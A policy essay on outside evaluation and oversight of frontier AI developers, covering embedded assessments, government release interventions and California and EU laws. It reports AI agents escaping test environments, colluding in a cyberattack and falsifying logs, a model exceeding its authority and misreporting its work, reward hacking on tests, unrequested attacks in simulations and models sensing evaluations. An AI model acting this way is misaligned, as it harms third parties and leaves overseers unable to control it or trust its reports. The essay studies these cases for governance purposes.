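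GAO cannot fine an AI company, but it reports to Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, was about to take over the committee that oversees homeland security. This may partly explain why all four developers answered in writing. They may also have answered because the report was bound to attract publicity and because answering is much easier than repairing a safeguard.

The covert method avoided any need to please the developers, but GAO could test only products already on sale. Unlike an invited evaluator, it could not see a model before release, examine its reasoning or try versions without safeguards. GAO also ran only one test per platform, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparisons between the companies.

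### Testing by invitation

Evaluators who want this deeper access need the developer's permission. Even testing public products can be risky for researchers without government backing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier work that found companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. A researcher who exposes a flaw could lose access to the product or face legal action.

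METR, a respected evaluator, relies heavily on invitations from developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them from partnerships with developers. The other three involved no company and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR refuses payment for this work but accepts free use of companies' models. It has disclosed that these arrangements encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It also shares a research centre with some employees of AI developers, and some of its staff are personally close to people at those companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, since other evaluators may have similar ones that they haven't disclosed.

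Developers often give outside evaluators very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then got only four days. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. UK AISI and another tester, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

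When tests are short, evaluators may run out of time before finding a flaw, and then they have nothing adverse to report and the developer has nothing to answer. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. This criticism has some force when outsiders have four days to show that a model is dangerous and the developer can release it if they fail. But ending evaluations would not by itself return the burden to the companies, and the public would know even less.

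Developers also fund some of the evaluators that help to assess their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations, 68% of which were internal. The remaining evaluations, about 166, amount to roughly two per system card, and the same evaluators recur across developers. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

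The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other connections. An evaluator with only two or three possible funders may be reluctant to offend one, though concentrated funding doesn't prove that anyone has softened a result. Independence is still disputed when the money is philanthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

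OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to flatter, but assessors still have a reason to please OpenAI because it chooses whom to invite next time. Duflo and colleagues removed that incentive in Gujarat by assigning auditors at random.

Developers can also control what evaluators publish. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2025) scored five companies' safety policies, and all five got 0% on whether they had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The score covers only commitments, so it doesn't show that any of the companies interfered. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. It later published extracts from its contracts, one of which requires assessors to get written approval before publishing. Another exempts academic work based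 on models that are already public. An assessor who finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model may therefore be unable to warn the public until the model is released.

Technical measures can reduce some of this dependence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that develops standards for AI audits, ran a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the questions prevents a developer from training its model to pass them, but the developer can still decide whether to allow the test.

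### Embedded assessments

Most outside evaluators send questions to a model through an interface and study its answers. This tells them little about what happens inside the company, where developers increasingly give their own AI agents access to important systems. In 2026, several developers disclosed that research models had broken out of testing environments. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz praised them for reporting it but pointed out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what had happened.

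*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can interview staff, read incident reports and check whether anyone acts on monitoring alarms. They can also examine very sensitive systems under the company's physical security, which would be harder to arrange remotely.

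The second embedded assessment followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that summer. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, spent six days at the company. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The team was also too small to review all the material, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

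That experience supports the claim in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators can work in a developer's offices and still lack the data, time or staff to establish what happened.

Better access to the model doesn't remove all doubt either, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well during an evaluation and differently once in use. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might stop its release or cause someone to erase some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in a version without those threats. Apollo needed access to the reasoning to discover this, and even then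 could not be sure what the model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

An embedded evaluator may be able to avoid part of this problem by reading records of agents' ordinary work, which can show how they behave when they aren't being tested. But reviewing these records is slow, and a developer that controls which ones the evaluator sees could leave out the worst.

An evaluator can have employee-like access without being independent. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release. Accenture has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy, but overlooking something serious could damage its reputation. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach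 will create meaningful oversight.

Beyond access, Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter that list the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not embarrassing conclusions, and the evaluators would say if a removal mattered. A named senior employee would have to review the recommendations, and the company would publish which ones it intended to adopt and report on its progress. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. As the method matures, the worst problems would go to a government if nothing else had worked.

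Most of these steps are forms of external leverage, and the public reply amounts to a duty to respond. They would also produce the records that Casper's team found scarce, because evaluators who stayed on could check whether a fix had been made and whether it worked. But developers would adopt the whole arrangement voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive has committed his company to continuing embedded assessments, and OpenAI's has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Either company could still narrow that access after an unwelcome report, unless a contract or a law prevented it.

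### The developers' case for cooperation

Developers argue that outside testing works best as a joint effort. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third parties can confirm a company's safety claims, contribute independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. In this view, an evaluator improves the developer's judgement and does not need to overrule it.

The case is strongest on the quality of evidence, because poorly designed tests can overstate or understate what advanced models can do. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. Tests can also understate danger. UK AISI found that a larger computing budget improved performance in simulated cyberattacks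 by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget it tried.

Developers can help evaluators avoid both kinds of mistake. OpenAI shares guidance on getting the best performance out of its models and, since GPT-5, has let METR and Apollo read the models' reasoning. It has also given some testers versions without the usual safeguards, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A company that regarded every evaluator as an opponent would probably share less. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts this drawback of leverage, which is a good reason not to punish developers simply because a reviewer found something.

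Cooperation has practical limits too, some of them reasonable. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded evaluators could come across trade secrets, and that supervising them takes staff time. They think vetting, confidentiality rules and a dedicated liaison can manage these problems, as in other industries. Developers also worry about being sued over conduct that evaluators uncover. This is a less sympathetic reason for keeping evaluators out, since finding such conduct is part of their job.

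Developers have given reasons why evaluators need their cooperation, but those reasons don't justify leaving the evaluators' findings unanswered. OpenAI reviews assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it could review its replies to each recommendation in the same way. It published such replies for gpt-oss, including its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

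## Model releases delayed or changed in 2026

Explaining a rejected recommendation is far easier for a developer than withholding a model it wants to sell. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back new models, and OpenAI also paused some of its training. The US government intervened in two of these four cases, outside investigators took part in a third, and OpenAI says it acted on its own tests in the fourth.

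| Episode | Who reviewed | What they found | Leverage | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Amazon researchers, then the US government | A way around some safeguards | A binding export-control order | Anthropic withdrew the model and added a safeguard |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | US government testers | No published finding | A request, soon after the Fable 5 order | OpenAI limited the launch for about two weeks |
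| Hugging Face attack, July and August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part | Publicity and legal risk, but no power over OpenAI | OpenAI paused some training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's staff | The model exceeded its limits and misreported its work | No order | OpenAI cancelled an October launch |

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government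 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

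The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

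Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) counts 18 days to the end of the controls. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives 19, which matches the return of access.

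The order caused the withdrawal, since Anthropic objected to it but complied. The order's effect on safety is harder to establish. Anthropic might have blocked the technique without it, as developers often do when someone reports a jailbreak, though perhaps more slowly and with a filter that annoyed fewer customers. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Some of those promises extended work begun nearly two years earlier.

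Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which had prompted the shutdown. The government has not published its evidence.

Politics may also have influenced the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that Commerce most likely used a law that lets it privately notify a company that an export licence is required. Commerce often does this for computer chips bound for China, but the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

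Hashim relays reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that officials found Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "too difficult to talk to" and that a cofounder replaced him in White House meetings. President Trump had seen Anthropic as a national security threat, but called Amodei "nice" and "smart" after they talked at the G7 summit. Relations were therefore improving while Anthropic worked on the new filter, and either the better relations or the filter could have helped end the controls.

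The episode may also discourage people from reporting flaws. A business partner that finds a minor jailbreak now has to consider that reporting the flaw could shut down a product it sells. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, and the shutdown gives the company a reason to interpret that word narrowly.

A shared standard could reduce the problem. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low for added capability, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. But a scale written by developers and their business partners needs outside checking before a government relies on it.

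### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. They were apparently worried about what the model could do, and had not announced any specific fault in it.

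OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

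CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but he didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

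The government's request very probably changed how OpenAI launched the model, because the company accepted limits that it disliked and that were tighter than it had expected. The evidence that the government made the model safer is weaker, because OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway, and it has a reason to praise the process when it will soon need the government's goodwill for its next model.

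OpenAI could, in theory, have refused. A White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted", and said release decisions rested entirely with the companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But less than two weeks before news of the request broke, the Commerce Department had in effect taken a rival's best models off the market. This resembles the shadow of hierarchy, though the threat was another export-control order rather than a new law. Fear of such an order can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown.

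Some of Trump's allies opposed both interventions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that restricting American models would undercut the strategy for beating China. Axios also cited two security evaluations which found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model would deny attackers less than officials hoped. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear regulation and complained about building for "a moving target".

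### Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed an order on 2 June that was supposed to provide a regular procedure, but officials had not finished designing it when they intervened against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out how the review is meant to work:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models".
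2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The 30 days run before that early release, so the public may have to wait longer.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. If reviewers found a dangerous flaw on day 29, the order would not require the developer to fix it or explain why it hadn't.

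On 4 August officials went over the finished framework with a few large companies but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, and it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

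Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets officials test something close to what customers will use, but leaves the months of internal training and testing largely unreviewed. The framework would limit employees' access to a model during the review, which Nolan interprets as a possible restriction on the company's own use of it. But staff may have been using the model for some time before the review starts.

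Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the document on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Eight days later, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them.

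The government agreed with Protect Democracy in September on a narrower records request, then refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a draft of the executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. The government says it can't release those messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. If so, an organization may in practice need to be a developer's customer to get early access, which would make it hard for a university or charity without a contract to become a partner.

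### Leverage without published criteria

De Mooy accepts that governments should review models that could help with cyberattacks. But she argues that without published thresholds, time limits and outcomes, the review merely leaves decisions to officials' discretion, which depends on relationships and too often on politics. She wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when the time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has a different objection, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

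The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently and that the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. These changes would help catch technical mistakes, but they would not by themselves protect a developer the president disliked.

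Officials' discretion also weakens leverage as a way to get safety advice implemented. A threatened penalty gives a developer a reason to fix a flaw only if the fix makes the penalty less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would cost a developer 200. If a fix cuts the chance of a shutdown from 30% to 10%, it saves the developer an expected 40. If the chance stays at 30% because it depends on whether officials like the chief executive, the fix saves nothing, and the developer would do better to try to win over the officials.

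People excluded from the process can also lose a great deal. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calling the harm to the company "existential", according to Hashim. Neither Anthropic nor the government had to consult customers before cutting off their access.

Defenders of the interventions reply that the government had to act quickly. Hashim found the lack of standards frustrating but thought it good that the government was acting at all. Criminals could misuse a powerful model within days of its release, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Just Security argued that Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

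The government argues that disclosing the records could do "grave damage" to national security. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that developers might try to game the benchmarks to get around regulation, and that this would be harder if the benchmarks were kept secret.

These replies justify some kinds of secrecy better than others. If officials thought Amazon's technique was dangerous, they had good reason to act before writing a detailed policy. But they could have explained their concern during the following 18 days, and urgency can't justify withholding in October a framework dated 31 July. Officials could also keep the tests secret without keeping everything else secret. De Mooy notes that the government has long published the encryption strength that triggers export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish which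 kinds of AI ability trigger a review, how many models they have reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

The federal framework would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

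OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate through an embedded assessment, though with the gaps in access and time already described. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Nolan summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, two months before the break-in.

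On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). METR, Redwood and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August.

The published reports therefore can't have caused the pause, though the investigators may have told OpenAI some of their findings earlier. OpenAI restarted the largest run two days after the reports came out. The findings may have helped OpenAI decide that restarting was safe, or it may have finished its own repairs at about the same time. The investigators could not have made OpenAI wait longer.

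OpenAI would probably have paused some training without the investigators, because it had broken into another company and the attorneys general who had approved its restructuring could take it to court. The investigators' clearest contribution was an account of the attack that did not come solely from OpenAI. This matters for legitimacy and gave officials and customers something to question OpenAI about, but it is weak evidence that outside advice changed the company's conduct.

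Despite the repairs, on 20 September an internal research model that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had added safeguards. It reacted faster than it had to the warning signs before the July attack. No outside reviewer appears to have prompted this second pause.

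Outside testers also had accidents that summer. The AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards for these tests. Nolan also reports that Irregular, a testing company, mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access, and the model used it to break into another firm's systems. Evaluators who get deeper access to powerful models also need someone to check how they contain those models.

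### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with hard tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

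Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, so it may release an improved version.

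This is the strongest apparent case of a developer restraining itself without an outside order. OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developer conference, a bigger sacrifice than patching a jailbreak. No government request appears in any of the accounts. If Jain's explanation is accurate, evidence of a safety problem was enough to stop a release, at least when the company's own staff found it.

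But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers who hand an agent a long task need it to stay within its instructions and report truthfully what it did, so the faults that made GPT-6.1 more dangerous also made it a worse product. Axon had a similar reason to give up face recognition. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it already had a new flagship. And if September's pause covered GPT-6.1, the company might have struggled to finish it by October anyway.

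Political and legal pressure could also have contributed. The Journal's story appeared three days after OpenAI disclosed the chatbot incident and a day before the company joined a White House accord on AI safety. Rai notes that Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development, and that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database. California's attorney general served his subpoena on 1 October, too late to have caused the decision, but his office already had the right to meet regularly with OpenAI's executives. Launching a model that OpenAI knew was prone to exceed its authority would have given him more to investigate.

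OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, although it had rated the model's cyber abilities "critical", its highest level of danger. The pressure had grown by late September, but OpenAI's different decision about GPT-6.1 suggests that the newer model's test results mattered as well as scrutiny.

It is less clear that OpenAI would have stopped for an outsider. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6's most capable version, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra. This case isn't equivalent to GPT-6.1's, because customers got GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards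 on, and the institute published its results only after the release. For GPT-6.1, OpenAI set the safety standard, ran the tests and decided the consequences of failing them, so it could have lowered the standard without refusing anyone's recommendation.

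## What laws, accords and proposals let reviewers do

A law can at least stop a developer from quietly lowering its own safety standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

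The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

### What SB 53 gives outside reviewers

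SB 53 gives outside reviewers no right to see anything. A developer must describe its approach to using outside reviewers and state with each new model how much they were involved. It could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

The law helps reviewers in two indirect ways. First, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to respond publicly to every evaluator's recommendation within 30 days, the state could enforce that promise. But the threat of a penalty also gives the developer a reason to promise very little. Second, the law bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer would be taking a legal risk if it claimed a clean result from outside testers who had found a serious danger.

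Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Avoiding such a small penalty would rarely justify postponing a launch, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs, but lawyers could dispute whether the attack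 met the other conditions.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will give the governor and legislature an annual summary without company names. The state can therefore learn of a danger from a report without the developer facing public pressure.

### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

SB 53 is much weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have made developers hire outside auditors and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols but wanted them based on "empirical evidence and science".

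Newsom then commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The legislature had adopted some of the group's ideas more fully than others.

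| What the experts favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of risks and safeguards | Published frameworks, and a report with each new model |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Both, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who assess or manage serious risks, but not for contractors |
| Oversight of models in use inside the company | Confidential summaries of the risks, normally every three months |
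| A way to update which models the rules cover | Annual advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology |
| Independent evaluation | Disclosure of any outside evaluation, but no duty to have one |
| Legal protection for outside safety researchers | Nothing |

The result came quickly largely because a bill was already pending. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, had introduced SB 53 before the experts finished, so no one had to find a sponsor for their recommendations. Newsom had asked for evidence before he would regulate, so a second veto, of a narrower bill based on his own experts' report, would have been hard to justify.

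But SB 53 did not come from the report alone. Its whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster were already in SB 1047. SB 53 also states that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law mainly made that practice compulsory and more consistent, including for companies that might otherwise have stopped.

Opponents also had leverage, because the bill still needed votes and a signature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the provisions legislators had removed or weakened to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

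The pending bill therefore gave the experts enough leverage to secure disclosure, which was a small burden on developers, but not mandatory outside review. The best evidence of that limit is the audit requirement, which was in SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53 but was later dropped from SB 53.

Legislators also dropped a provision in an earlier draft that let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology instead advises the legislature on such changes, and the legislature has no duty to respond.

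*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, defends the law as a first step. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

### Approved auditors whom nobody has to hire

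California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026 to improve that checking. CIO Dive described them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme for approving "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers.

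As written, neither law requires developers to use these auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire one to operate in California. An approved organisation must report every year on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found or whether developers fixed the problems.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to seek an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider whether the developer had an audit that met the state's standards, though this doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft might have gone further and protected developers from liability for certified models, according to LegiPlex's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill SB813*. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January 2026 version that would have created a permanent AI safety commission, but the final law has no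 such body.

SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. California's agency can suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest or dishonest reports, but a similar power did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. The reform there included random assignment of auditors and repeat tests, which SB 813 doesn't require.

Independent funding would need to be large. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits for free, for a model from the same family as the attackers.

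AB 1405 adds some protection. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must avoid financial interests that could impair its judgement, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But an auditor can take a job with the audited company once the audit ends, although an earlier draft of the bill would have required a 12-month wait.

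### From a European alert to a recall

The California experts had pointed to a stronger arrangement in the European Union. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, even if the model falls below the act's usual threshold for extra regulation. The panel has up to 60 members. It cannot order a developer to do anything, but its alert goes to a body that can. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 set out the steps:

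1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. It sends the AI Office an alert with the facts and its reasons.
2. The Commission informs a board of national representatives and may open an inquiry.
3. The Commission may demand documents and information from the developer. It can hold a discussion with the company first.
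4. If it needs to investigate further, it may evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can demand access to the model, up to and including its source code.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
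6. If the developer refuses the information, the access or the remedy, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Even a 1% chance of paying that maximum is an expected loss of €6 million, more than California could collect for any single violation. This is the kind of fire-alarm oversight McCubbins and Schwartz described, and here someone is able to respond to the alarm.

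The weakness of the EU AI Act's alert process is that the Commission may respond at each step but doesn't have to. An alert from the panel leads to an inquiry only if the Commission agrees to hold one, and the act sets no deadline for moving from an alert to a recall. Officials might delay, for example, to avoid confronting a large American company during a trade dispute. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use them.

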